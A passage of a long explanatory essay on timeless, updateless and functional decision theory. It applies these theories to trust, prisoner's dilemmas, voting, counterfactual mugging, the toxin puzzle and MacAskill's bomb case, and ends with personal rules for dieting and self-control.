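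We can also describe the original driver as someone who reads her passenger perfectly 8% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. Critch's *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem* treats trust similarly, using a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes in which the predictor is perfect 10% of the time and otherwise guesses at random. One-boxing still earns far more on average. Likewise, when somebody gives you a great opportunity and hopes that you won't exploit it, there was some chance that they understood you when they decided to trust you. Your reason to be loyal is stronger when the opportunity was worth more and when they understood you better.

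In *Deserving Trust, II*, Critch separates this from reputation. His model is his father, who kept every promise he made to the young Critch. When someone who trusted him can no longer see what he does or punish him for it, Critch asks himself whether they would have trusted him if they had imagined this moment beforehand. In an earlier post, *Newcomb's problem happened to me*, he claimed that thought experiments of this kind "approximately happen" in ordinary life.

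Critch also argues that an agent may itself be the simulation. The part of Leo that decides whether to repay, he would say, can't be sure it isn't operating in Maria's imagination before the loan. Critch doesn't need the imagined Leo to be conscious, only to decide as the real one does. This is easier to accept about a machine that has copied your brain than about a colleague. Maria's idea of Leo consists mostly of things she has seen him do, such as returning a drill or being rude to a waiter. She has probably never seen him decide whether to repay a debt that nobody could enforce. Critch describes such predictions as weaker and noisier than the real thing but still informative. Maria's may be informative too, but it's hard to quantify how much of it depends on the reasoning Leo is now going through.

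That figure is probably lower if Leo has only recently accepted TDT, because Maria formed her opinion of him before that. She may have trusted him because he is soft-hearted, in which case a new argument for repaying her has no bearing on why she lent him the money.

### Strangers who choose alike

When two players share reasoning, neither has to predict the other, but their reasoning usually has to be linked much more strongly. Suppose two people play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Let *s* be the probability that the other player's choice depends on the same reasoning as yours, so that they do whatever you do. Otherwise they choose independently and cooperate half the time.

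- cooperate: *s* × 3 + (1 − *s*) × 1.5 = 1.5 + 1.5*s*
- defect: *s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 3 = 3 − 2*s*

Cooperating is better if *s* is above 3/7, or about 43%. The behaviour of the independent players doesn't change this threshold much. It would be a third if they always defected and a half if they always cooperated. The 8% that was enough for the hitchhiker is far too low here, because the gain from mutual cooperation is no bigger than the gain from exploiting a cooperator.

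At the threshold, the players would make the same choice in 5/7 of their games, or about 71%. But we can't work out *s* from how often people make the same choice, just as we couldn't for the players who each cooperated 89% of the time.

Dai doubts that *s* is often high. *Application of functional updateless timeless decision theory to everyday life*, a wiki page that collects opinions on the question, quotes his view that "logical correlations between ordinary humans are probably pretty low". He says this is only an intuition, because he doesn't know how to do the calculation. He also thinks some people apply UDT to human life too enthusiastically, and that he should push back because people associate the theory with him.

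One suggestion in the discussion *I don't like wearing bike helmets* was that someone weighing a risk should multiply it by the number of people who make the decision in the same way. A commenter imagined two people who both follow this advice but look for their figures in different places. He didn't know how to tell whether they should count each other as deciding in the same way, and he pointed out that there is no complete mathematical theory of this even for AIs.

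People might still behave as if their choices were linked. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tested this in 1983 on 20 friends and colleagues, hoping they would see that they were all in the same position and cooperate. In Oesterheld's simplified version of the game, a player who cooperates gives each of the 19 others $2, and a player who defects gets $5 for herself. Each player gets $38 if everybody cooperates and $5 if everybody defects. If a share *s* of the others do what you do because they reason as you do, cooperating brings you *s* × $38 and costs you $5. Cooperating therefore pays if *s* is above about 13%, which takes only three of the other players, so a weak link to each player can be enough when there are many of them.

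Fourteen of Hofstadter's players defected and six cooperated. The cooperators whose reasons Oesterheld quotes didn't use this argument. Dan Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it, Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Scott Buresh came closest to treating the choices as linked. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and assumed that the others were like him. He calculated that six or seven would cooperate and that he would make about three times as much by defecting, and concluded that he should defect. He used himself as evidence about what the others would choose, but treated their choices as fixed when he made his own.

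Experiments by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, whose results Oesterheld quotes from a later paper, give some evidence on the other side. People played three versions of a prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated 3% of the time when they learned that the other player had defected, 16% when they learned that the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they learned nothing. Since the same people played all three versions, many of them must have cooperated when they knew nothing but defected in both of the other versions.

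A selfish CDT agent would not behave this way, because it defects in all three versions. We would not expect this from kindness or concern for reputation either, since those should make people more likely to cooperate with someone who has already cooperated. One explanation is that people see their own choice as a sign of what the other player will do, or even as a way of determining it, and stop seeing it that way once they know the other player's choice. The standard explanation is that people are irrational here, and may not stop to work out that they would defect in either case.

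Oesterheld also cites a 2009 study in which Fischer found that people were more likely to cooperate if they thought the other player would probably make the same choice. They may have cooperated because they expected this, or they may have decided to cooperate first and then hoped the other player would too. These experiments show at most how people think their choices are linked to other people's, and those who act as if their choice determined a stranger's may be wrong about the stranger.

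Oesterheld leans towards thinking that people don't have strong intuitions of this kind in everyday situations. If most people don't reason timelessly, someone who adopts TDT has less in common with them than she did before. She may cooperate because of an argument that the other player has never heard, and then her cooperation gives her no reason to expect his.

### Voting

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* uses elections to argue that shared reasoning is common. Suppose Kang has 50,220 votes and his opponent, Kodos, has 50,833. Olga is one of 900 Kang supporters still at home, all deciding by the same reasoning whether to vote. According to CDT, her vote would only raise Kang's total to 50,221, and he would still lose. If she thinks of herself as settling what that reasoning recommends, she is choosing between 50,220 votes, with which Kang loses,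 and 51,120, with which he wins by 287.

If the votes of 900 people depend on the same calculation as Olga's, TDT gives her a reason to vote. Arbital suggests that voters may be linked in this way to others who think like them, but it offers no evidence. The usual evidence about voters can't establish this link. Olga and her neighbour Paul are both retired teachers, and a pollster who learned that one had voted would become more confident that the other had too. But Paul votes out of habit, while Olga calculates whether to vote, so he would still vote if her calculation came out differently.

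Rain can similarly lower turnout in every street at once, so turnout in Olga's street is good evidence about turnout in the next one. But if Olga votes despite the rain, her vote doesn't make anyone in the next street more likely to vote.

To find the people whose votes depend on Olga's reasoning, we have to hold fixed the weather and everyone's habits and upbringing, and ask who would act differently if that reasoning had led to a different conclusion. Only people using that reasoning would. The pollster's correlation includes everyone who resembles Olga for any reason, so it may be very strong even if nobody else in town is thinking about the election as she is.

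Shared reasoning may also help the other side, because Kodos's supporters also have to decide whether to bother voting for their candidate. If 500 of the 900 people favour Kang and 400 favour Kodos, a decision to vote gains Kang a net of only 100 votes, and he still loses by 513.

Suppose each extra vote raises Kang's chance of winning by 1 in 100,000, and voting costs each person $20 worth of time. If Olga considers only the effect of her own vote, she should vote only if his victory is worth more than $2 million to her. If 900 like-minded supporters share her reasoning, that reasoning raises his chance by about 0.9%. Counting only her own $20, she now needs his victory to be worth only about $2,200 to her. But if she wants him to win for everyone's sake, she should presumably count everyone's time as well. The 900 trips cost $18,000 altogether, which is 0.9% of $2 million, so his victory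 must again be worth more than $2 million to her.

So shared reasoning can matter a great deal to a voter who counts only the burden of voting on herself, but not to one who counts the burden on everybody, as long as each extra vote helps about as much as the last. Dai could therefore be right that UDT probably gives the same advice as standard decision theory about voting and giving to charity, even if people's choices depended on one another more than he thinks. The exception would be a group large enough to change the result almost by itself. The commenter on bike helmets was sceptical about elections too, and said he wasn't aware of a good argument for coordinating votes this way.

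### Partners who meet again

Oesterheld argues that we should cooperate with distant civilisations whose inhabitants think as we do, even though we can never interact with them. But he thinks that such shared reasoning rarely matters between people on Earth.

One of his reasons is that there are comparatively few people on Earth. In a vast universe, slight correlations with an enormous number of agents may together matter more than all the effects of a choice. With only the people on Earth, the effects may well matter more.

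He also argues that people seldom play a one-off prisoner's dilemma against somebody they know to be very similar to them. They usually meet again, so each can respond to what the other did. Suppose the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 may be repeated, and the other player follows *tit for tat*, cooperating in the first game and then copying your previous move. If the chance of another game is always two-thirds, there will be three games on average. Cooperating every time then gives an expected total of 9, as does alternating between defecting and cooperating, while defecting every time gives 7. If the chance is any higher, it's best to cooperate every time.

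A CDT agent can see this because its own cooperation causes the other player to cooperate later, whether or not the two players think alike. For most colleagues, neighbours and shopkeepers, a two-thirds chance of meeting again is much easier to satisfy than a 43% chance of sharing the reasoning behind a choice.

Oesterheld's argument from evolution is weaker. He imagines a planet where agents often play such games against near-copies of themselves, and the winners have more copies. Agents who cooperate with their near-copies would spread there at the expense of agents who always defect. Earth is somewhat like this, since children resemble their parents and our ancestors often faced similar games. If people don't reason this way, the argument goes, the benefits can't have been large. But Oesterheld mentions that evolution could have made creatures cooperate directly with those like them, and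 Gary Drescher thinks that people take such links into account implicitly, without an explicit theory. If so, the lack of explicit reasoning is weak evidence of how strong the links are.

The argument from repeated games also doesn't cover the last time two people deal with each other. If Leo won't meet Maria again and nobody else will hear about the loan, CDT gives him no selfish reason to repay her. If they have worked together for ten years, she may well be right about people like him more than three times out of four, and if so, TDT recommends repaying. TDT probably doesn't recommend repaying a lender he met last week. An honest Leo would repay both without working out how often either lender is right about people like him.

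## Whether a person can form and keep an updateless plan

Leo repays Maria for something he has received, but in counterfactual mugging a person must decide whether to pay for a prize she can no longer win. Before the coin toss, she would have wanted to be someone who pays. After it lands tails, she may no longer care what would have happened on heads.

### Three ways to be selfish

In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai asks how somebody could build a selfish agent, hoping that the answer will help to explain human selfishness. He describes three designs:

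- A *reward-seeking* agent values its own perceptions, such as its own pleasure. AIXI, an idealised AI that no real computer could run, works this way.
- A *self-describing* agent has a fixed utility function over the whole world, which includes a detailed description of the agent from the time of its creation. It wants things to go well for whoever fits the description.
- A *narrowing* agent starts by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

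Only the self-describing agent pays Omega, because the person who would have received $10,000 on heads fits its description as well as the person who must give up $100 on tails. The reward-seeking agent has ruled out heads, so it no longer counts the perceptions it would have had if the coin had landed that way. The narrowing agent no longer cares about anyone who saw heads. Before the toss, both would have wanted to become agents that pay.

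Dai thinks people can't have started out as self-describing agents, because nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. A commenter answered that a brain may only need to point to the person it belongs to, much as a file position stored on a computer picks out data on that same computer. Such a pointer seems good enough for ordinary life, but it fails if there can be two of you.

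Suppose a machine will copy Quinn tonight. In the morning, one of the two Quinns will choose between $100 for himself and $200 for the other. Tonight, Quinn thinks he is equally likely to wake up as either of them, so he expects $50 on average if the chooser keeps the $100, and $100 if the chooser gives the other $200. He therefore hopes the chooser will give the money away. But in the morning, the chooser knows which Quinn he is, and if he is selfish he takes the $100. Defining Quinn's goal with a pointer to "me" doesn't preserve tonight's preference, because after the copying that pointer refers to a different person in each brain.

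Both Quinns exist, so this conflict doesn't depend on caring about events that never happened. The chooser's concern for "me" now excludes a man it included last night. An updateless agent's concern can't shift like this, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which person in it is "me". The agent may value one Quinn more than the other, but it has to fix the weights in advance. *Another attempt to explain UDT* expresses the updateless attitude as "You're all your copies at once", which the selfish chooser denies.

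### Paying for a branch one doesn't care about

One reader suspected that by "selfish" Dai meant "not updateless". Dai replied that he meant it in the ordinary sense of caring about oneself more than about others. The two are indeed different. In the copying case, an altruist has no conflict, since both at night and in the morning she wants the other copy to get the $200. In counterfactual mugging, even an altruist will refuse to pay Omega if she has updated on the coin landing tails and cares only about what can still happen.

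Suppose nobody copies Quinn, but Omega's coin has landed tails and he no longer cares about the heads branch. By his present values, he has no reason to pay. The expected gain of $4,950 that made paying attractive was $5,000 from heads minus $50 from tails. If he gives heads no weight, only a loss of $100 remains. He would once have wanted to pay, but that shows only that his preferences have changed. A UDT agent pays because it still values the heads branch.

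Quinn may have a reason to pay that depends on future offers. If he expects one more offer, with a new coin, then being disposed to pay will be worth $4,950 to him before that toss. Paying $100 today is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance that he will have that disposition by about two percentage points. But a CDT agent could reason the same way, and the reason disappears if Omega isn't coming back.

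Dai also considers two ways Quinn could change his values. If Quinn *freezes* his values, he keeps his present concerns from narrowing further. He will then pay after future tosses but not after this one, because he has already stopped caring about heads. Son-of-CDT has a similar exception for predictors who looked too early. If he *rewinds* his values, he treats the earlier narrowing as a mistake and undoes it, so he pays this time too. However, it isn't clear how far back he should go. If he rewinds to before his first observation, he'll care about everyone and won't be selfish at all.

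According to Dai, an AI that narrowed its values would judge the options by the values it had at the time, and so would freeze those values. He thinks people judge themselves by something more mysterious, which he calls "normativity" or "philosophy". They might decide to rewind, or they might keep a decision theory they think is irrational to avoid becoming too alien. Dai doesn't know which they should do.

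### The toxin puzzle

A person who does value the heads branch still has to form a plan to pay, and it isn't obvious that people can form such plans at will. The philosopher Gregory Kavka raised this difficulty in 1983. A billionaire offers Rosa $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A perfect lie detector will check her intention, and if she passes, the money will be in her account by morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep it. The rules forbid her to bind herself, for example by hiring someone to punish her if she doesn't drink.

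By the afternoon, Rosa will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She can foresee this at midnight. Kavka concluded that she can't intend to drink. We intend to do things because we see reasons to do them, and a prize for having an intention isn't a reason to carry it out.

Real lie detectors are less reliable. *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (Wapner 2024) gives current estimates of 70% to 80% accuracy for both true and false statements. At 75%, Rosa has a 75% chance of the money if she truthfully says that she intends to drink and a 25% chance if she lies, so the intention still adds $500,000 to her expected winnings. But Wapner concludes that a rational player can't use his model, because the course it recommends is irrational.

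The puzzle resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, except that the billionaire cares only about what Rosa intends, while the driver cares about what her passenger will do. If Rosa could sincerely intend to drink and then change her mind, she would get the money without the illness. But if she knows herself well, she can't intend to drink while foreseeing that she won't. What she can intend at midnight then depends on how she would choose in the afternoon, and TDT takes this dependence into account.

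Suppose she would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness and drinks only if she has the prize money. Being someone who drinks is the better policy if it raises her chance of passing the test by about one percentage point, or by less if she might have passed anyway. A TDT agent who accepts this expects that in the afternoon she will see a reason to drink, so at midnight she can intend to drink.

The puzzle remains for someone who wants the benefits of TDT but believes that drinking will be pointless when the time comes. Willpower won't help her, because she has no plan to apply it to. Anyone who makes the general commitment discussed earlier but still thinks the acts it requires are irrational may have the same trouble.

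### Gauthier, Bratman and Holton

Several philosophers have argued that a plan can give a person a reason to act that she wouldn't otherwise have. David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that if a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational, so are the choices that come from it. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, restates this as a rule that you should carry out the acts in a plan if following the plan maximised expected utility at some earlier time. By this rule, Rosa should drink. Greene points out that the rule, like the general commitment, doesn't specify when to evaluate the plan.

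In the 1990s, Gauthier retreated to a weaker rule, that a person should carry out a plan only if doing so will leave her better off than if she had never committed to it. Rosa should still drink, since $1,000,000 and a day's illness is better than nothing. But if someone threatens revenge that would harm her too, and is attacked anyway, she should not take revenge, because she would end up worse off than if she had never made the threat. Greene objects that agents who follow the weaker rule lose the advantages of making threats that others can predict they'll carry out.

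Michael Bratman, a philosopher who studies planning, looks at how a person will feel about her choice when the plan is over. Suppose Rosa decides on Sunday to swim every morning, but at six on Tuesday she would rather stay in bed. By lunchtime she'll be glad if she swam and sorry if she didn't. Bratman thinks this can make it rational to keep to the plan despite her preference at six. But if she drinks the toxin, she'll spend the evening wishing she hadn't, since the money was already hers. So Bratman thinks she shouldn't drink it and therefore can't rationally form the intention to drink it.

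The following table applies these tests to people who have all planned in advance to do the act described.

| Act | Gauthier in 1986 | Gauthier's later rule | Bratman's regret test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting up to swim | Do it | Do it | Do it |
| Drinking the toxin | Do it | Do it | Don't |
| Paying the driver once safe in the city | Do it | Do it | Don't |
| Paying Omega after tails | Do it | Don't | Don't |

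UDT matches Gauthier's original rule in every row if the plan is evaluated early enough. Bratman's test supports ordinary self-control but none of the acts for which philosophers invented timeless theories.

Richard Holton, who writes on the will, asks instead whether the person should reopen the question. He describes a resolution as an intention that people form partly to withstand the contrary inclinations they expect to have. It can be rational to have a habit of not reconsidering resolutions, even if reconsidering a particular one would change the person's mind. Rosa can therefore get up and swim without first deciding again that swimming is best.

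This is a more realistic account of how people keep plans than an updateless calculation repeated at every step. But it's harder to apply to the toxin. Tiredness may distort Rosa's judgement at six in the morning, so she has a reason to trust her Sunday judgement more. Her judgement about the toxin may be sound, and she can already see at midnight that she will gain nothing further by drinking it. Like resolute choice, Holton's account requires an earlier resolution, and Quinn has none to keep if Omega turns up without warning.

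### A bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that some updateless plans are so bad to carry out that the theory behind them must be wrong. In his example, you are the last person in the universe, with a happy life ahead of you, and you must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take it. A predictor who died long ago simulated you, and she put the bomb in the left-hand box if and only if she predicted that you would take the right-hand one. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take the right-hand box. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion times.

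CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking the left-hand box with the bomb in it. An agent with a policy of taking the left-hand box burns only if the predictor makes a mistake. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as in Parfit's hitchhiker, this risk costs a billionth of a billionth of a dollar on average. A policy of taking the right-hand box costs $100 almost every time. The original TDT doesn't seem to avoid the problem, because the predictor's simulation makes the bomb's presence depend on the agent's decision procedure, and TDT doesn't hold such facts fixed.

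MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the one that brings the most. Demski replied in the comments on MacAskill's essay that the problem includes an error rate, so other outcomes were possible. He thinks we should specify how agents come to face a choice, then judge a policy by how well it does over all the possibilities. By that standard, the agent who burns followed a very good policy, even though it turned out badly in this case.

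MacAskill thinks that judging by prior beliefs gives absurd results even without predictors. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then found you preferred hummus. Your prior would favour avocado, but you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that the policy with the highest expected utility by your prior is to choose whichever you turn out to like. This resolves the sandwich case but not the bomb case, where the best policy requires an act that is terrible given what you now know.

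A drawback of Guaranteed Payoffs is that it implies the hitchhiker should keep her $1,000 once she is in the city, since she is then certain that she is safe. But someone could treat her case differently from the bomb case on narrower grounds. The hitchhiker is alive because she is a person who pays, whereas the person looking at the bomb has gained nothing from being someone who takes the left-hand box, since otherwise she would only have lost $100. Her policy benefits her only in histories in which the predictor was right. Gauthier's later rule distinguishes the cases in the same way, so someone who follows it could pay the driver and still refuse the left-hand box.

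Selfish values make a difference here too. Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated person saw. If the simulated person saw no bomb, the prediction doesn't depend on what you do when you see one, and an updateless agent also takes the right-hand box. If the simulated person did see a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. A selfish person gives that possibility no weight, since the simulation will end whatever she does, so she should pay the $100 for the right-hand box. Before looking, she would have bound herself to take the left-hand box, but she didn't, and by her present values she has no reason to act as though she had.

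No real person could be as certain as the example requires. Suppose there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that nobody made a prediction and a coin toss decided whether to plant the bomb. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a policy of taking the left-hand box costs $100 on average, about the same as paying for the right-hand box. With any more doubt than that, someone following UDT would take the right-hand box. The example therefore tests whether UDT is correct, but it is a poor guide to what people following UDT would actually do.

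### Judging the act or the policy

Schwarz makes a similar objection with lower stakes in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you're sure you will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because the blackmailer would probably have left you alone if you were someone who refuses. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant, since you can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He allows that it may be good to *be* an agent who refuses, and that an engineer might have reason to build one, but he doesn't think it follows that refusing is rational. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

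The underlying idea, which he explains in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, is that a person controls only her present choice at any moment and should treat her later choices like those of another agent. Two people who defect in a prisoner's dilemma would both have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, the best plan for a series of choices may include acts that aren't rational on their own. A defender of FDT can agree that a person should consider only what she controls. But the defender will say that she controls whatever depends on her decision procedure, so the disagreement about policies is partly the old disagreement about dependence.

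Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents always do better than CDT agents. Suppose having children would make your life miserable, but your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, you probably wouldn't exist. You would rather be miserable than not exist, so under FDT you should have children. A CDT agent in the same position has none and lives a much better life. FDT's defenders could reply that you probably exist only because FDT led your father to have children. But existing is another benefit you already have, so Schwarz wouldn't count it as a reason to follow FDT.

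His own proposal is to change what the agent cares about. A person who is too proud to give in to blackmail will refuse even if she follows CDT. If two sisters care as much about each other's prison sentences as about their own, they'll cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Such people are doing what they want, so they don't need to carry out plans that they now think pointless. But pride is less selective than a calculation can be. Kate, whose files the criminal locked, would refuse out of pride even if he had attacked every firm he could reach without predicting how anyone would respond.

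Greene compares the dispute to a disagreement about how to run an experiment. Two-boxing does better if we vary only the act, and one-boxing does better if we vary the agent's decision theory before the prediction. Greene would vary the theory, because it seems odd that rationality should handicap an agent who has accurate beliefs and hasn't been unlucky.

His approach doesn't clearly support burning to death, though. It counts the causal effects of adopting a decision theory, and adopting one can't affect a prediction made before the agent was born. In that case, we would be testing whatever produced the agent. MacAskill's predictor is long dead, so she may well have made her prediction too early for the agent's theory to affect it.

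### Doing what you would have bound yourself to do

Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) takes a position between Schwarz's and that of FDT's defenders. It begins with a problem without a predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, all within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on, and the utility of each piece to her equals its fraction of the apple. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units of utility.

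Taking each piece makes Eve slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, because one more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite number. So she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after ten pieces, she would keep nearly all the apple and stay in Eden. Some defenders of standard decision theory conclude that the theory is fine and that Eve merely lacks a useful ability. Meacham replies that being able to bind herself would put her in a different situation, and that doing well there doesn't excuse a theory that leads her to disaster in this one.

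His alternative, *cohesive decision theory*, tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. He values a strategy *CS*, which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, as follows:

CoEU(*CS*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *CS*) × *iu*(*w*)

The sum runs over possible worlds *w*. The first term is the agent's initial degree of belief in *w*, supposing she follows the strategy, and the second is her initial utility for *w*. She finds the best strategy and performs the act it assigns to her present situation.

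Like Schwarz, Meacham wants a theory of which acts are rational, but he judges an act by the strategy it belongs to, as FDT's defenders do. The agent doesn't need willpower, foresight or a prior plan, so she can use the rule even when Omega arrives without warning. The colon in the formula can stand for either a causal or an evidential connection, so Meacham doesn't need to suppose that false mathematics is true.

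Greene shows that this freedom causes problems. If the colon is read evidentially, the theory tells people not to smoke in the smoking lesion case. If it is read causally, the agent must ask whether her strategy could still affect the prediction. Meacham would prefer to treat her initial beliefs as those she should have with no evidence, but then she doesn't know whether the prediction has already been made. She should take both boxes if she gives less than about a 0.1% probability to the prediction still being ahead of her, and it's hard to say what probability she should give.

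A person's initial utilities are also a problem, because they are those of a baby. Meacham offers a second version of the formula, which combines a person's present utilities with her best estimate of her initial beliefs. This resembles Dai's idea of freezing one's values while going back to earlier beliefs. But under this version, Quinn should refuse Omega if his present utilities give no value to anything that happens on heads. Cohesive decision theory can specify which beliefs a person should use, but not whether she should care about a world she knows she isn't in.

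### What self-control could fix

Meacham says that "binding" could mean either having an extra option that takes an agent straight to the outcome of a plan or having the strength of will to carry the plan out. Strength of will doesn't help an agent who always follows CDT. She would carry out a plan that agrees with CDT anyway, and she can carry out any other plan only by ceasing to follow CDT.

So we can ask whether each human obstacle would remain if the person had perfect self-control and foresight. If Rosa wants to swim but stays in bed, her obstacle would disappear. So would the obstacle for someone who sincerely accepts that she should drink the toxin but loses her nerve when she sees the vial, or who forgets her policy, or who can't work out what it requires. These failures of ability are good reasons not to count on people to follow an updateless plan, but they give us no reason to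 think the plan is wrong.

Quinn would still refuse to pay Omega, and more self-control would only make him refuse more steadily. He has made no mistake about the coin or the money, and he cares about what actually happens to him. These values are expensive enough that, before the toss, he should be willing to spend up to $4,950 on a device that would force him to pay, but that doesn't show he is wrong to have them. Unless he comes to think that he should rewind his values, he has a reason to reject UDT as a standard for his own choices. So does anyone who, on reflection, would rather lose $100 than burn.

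Quinn can still accept much of what the timeless theories recommend. If he agrees that the driver's decision depended on his own, he can pay her gladly, because he is alive as a result. He can drink the toxin for the same reason. Threats are harder for him, because once a blackmailer has ignored his policy of refusing, the policy has brought him nothing, and anyone who can predict him will know that he is going to pay. He would need something like Schwarz's pride to keep refusing.

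## Rules and resolutions people can use, and how they fail

People who try to live by TDT mostly use it for everyday matters such as snacks, exercise and flossing. They suppose that the decision they make now also settles their later ones, much as a TDT agent supposes that her decision settles what her copies do. This doesn't require a predictor or a stranger who reasons the same way, because the later decisions are their own.

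### A hundred pounds

In *How I Lost 100 Pounds Using TDT* (2011), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that he used to buy garlic knots at a pizza shop on his way home from class. One day he realised that he wouldn't be so fat if he didn't keep buying them. Until then he had weighed a snack now against a slimmer body at some point in the future, and had chosen the snack. This time he asked himself whether he would give up the knots if he could enjoy, that same day, the full effect of never having eaten them. He found that he would, by a wide margin. He walked past the shop, and he says he never went back there for a snack.

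He then made rules for the rest of his diet. He decided how much of each meal was worth eating and forbade himself any more. When he felt tempted, he reminded himself that he would choose the same way next time, so he was choosing what he would always do. He cut out dinner and all snacks except water. He weighed himself every day against a baseline. If he was below it, he lowered the baseline and let himself cheat a little. If he was too far above it, he gave up every meal option with more calories than his average.

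Mowshowitz did this before he had heard of TDT, and later recognised it in Yudkowsky's one-sentence summary. When critics of using TDT in everyday life ask where anyone would find another TDT agent to be linked to, Mowshowitz answers that you are linked to yourself.

This story is one man's recollection, and we can't tell what he would have weighed without the theory. Mowshowitz warns that diets like this hardly ever work. He thinks he had five unusual advantages: strong willpower about food, a liking for rules, complete belief in what he was doing, a life that let him put up with hunger for a while, and the assumption from the start that every change was permanent.

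His readers disagreed about how much TDT had to do with it. One said that he had only needed something to convince himself with, and that quantum mechanics or evolutionary biology might have worked as well. Another thought he had succeeded because he imagined the benefit as already here, which made it as vivid as the garlic knots. A third had used the same method to start flossing. Every evening he told himself that whatever he did that night he would probably do every night, and to his surprise it worked. He thought the method suited flossing because the situation is almost the same every day.

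### Making a rule

We can turn this into a procedure. Suppose Sam passes a tray of doughnuts in the work cafeteria every morning and usually takes one.

1. *Name the class of situations.* Sam's class is "weekday mornings in the cafeteria". "Whenever I'm tempted by anything" would be too broad, because he has no idea what a good policy for that would be.
2. *Ask which policy is best for the whole class.* He should imagine a year of following each policy, and compare the results as though they all arrived today.
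3. *Write down the boundary and the exceptions.* Sam decides that pastries count as doughnuts, and that he may have one at a colleague's leaving party.
4. *Decide when the rule may be reopened.* Sam will look at it again on the first Sunday of each month, after lunch. He may also drop it at any time if he feels ill or a doctor advises him to.

People are most likely to oversimplify at the second step. *TDT for Humans*, an essay from a 30-part series of self-improvement exercises, gives a first version of the theory, "TDT 101", in which you commit, whenever you make a decision, to making the same decision in all similar situations. Taken literally, this leaves Sam with two policies, a doughnut every day or none at all.

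Say each doughnut costs him $2.50 in money and health. If he has one every day, each is worth only $2 to him, so he loses $2.50 over a five-day week. If he never has one, he gains and loses nothing. But if he has one only on Fridays, it's a treat worth $4 to him, so he gains $1.50. The Friday policy is the best of the three, and he'll miss it if he assumes he must do the same thing every day. A policy can also depend on what he has done recently. One of Mowshowitz's readers observed that he sometimes skips junk food because he has been eating it all week.

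The fourth step matters because a rule can be bad for the person following it. Another reader warned that some people who try to lose weight by eating much less end up exhausted and very cold without losing fat. They need to change the rule and perhaps see a doctor, and more resolve would only make things worse. Sam can learn from what has happened when he reviews his rule on the set date. He isn't allowed to reconsider it at the counter, so that he doesn't mistake appetite for new information.

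### How today's choice is linked to later ones

Sam has no obvious reason to weigh a whole year when he is choosing one doughnut. Mowshowitz thought timeless decision theory had helped him overcome *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to value a reward much more as it gets close.

Suppose Tess divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of days she must wait for it. Every afternoon she can eat a slice of cake, which is worth 6 to her at once, or go without and feel better the next day, which is worth 10. Today she prefers the cake, by 6 to 5. But when she thinks about tomorrow's choice, the cake is worth 3 and going without is worth 3.33, so she wants to go without tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, she'll prefer the cake again.

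If she treats four days' choices as a single choice, eating the cakes adds up to 12.5 and going without adds up to 12.83, so she skips the cake today. This makes sense only if the later choices are linked to today's. Let *s* be the probability that they would change with it. By skipping the cake, she loses 1 today and gains *s* × 1.33 over the next three days, so *s* has to be above 75%. If she counts a whole week, the later gain is *s* × 2.62 and the threshold falls to 38%.

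Two different things could link the choices. The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes one in *Breakdown of Will*, which a reader quoted in reply to Mowshowitz's post. He says a person with willpower stakes her expected future self-control on each temptation. If Tess skips the cake, she has some evidence that she'll skip it tomorrow too, which makes the sacrifice seem worthwhile. If she eats it, she has less reason to trust that she'll keep her rule tomorrow, and so less reason to try.

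This is an ordinary causal effect, and a CDT agent would take it into account. Today's choice changes what Tess believes tomorrow, which changes what she does. The other possible link is subjunctive dependence. If Tess forgets by tomorrow what she did today, and today's choice has no effect on her habits, Ainslie's mechanism cannot operate. But if she goes through the same reasoning tomorrow, she will still reach the same conclusion, just as the calculator on Venus shows the same answer as the one on Mars.

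Mowshowitz's decision to walk past the pizza shop could have this second link only to later occasions on which he went through the same reasoning again. If one computation had settled all his visits, he would have refused the knots the day before as well. He hadn't, so the reasoning that made him walk past was new. *TDT for Humans* makes a similar point in a reply to a reader. People who are dieting think consciously about only a small fraction of what they eat, so a conscious decision about food is already unlike most of their other decisions about food.

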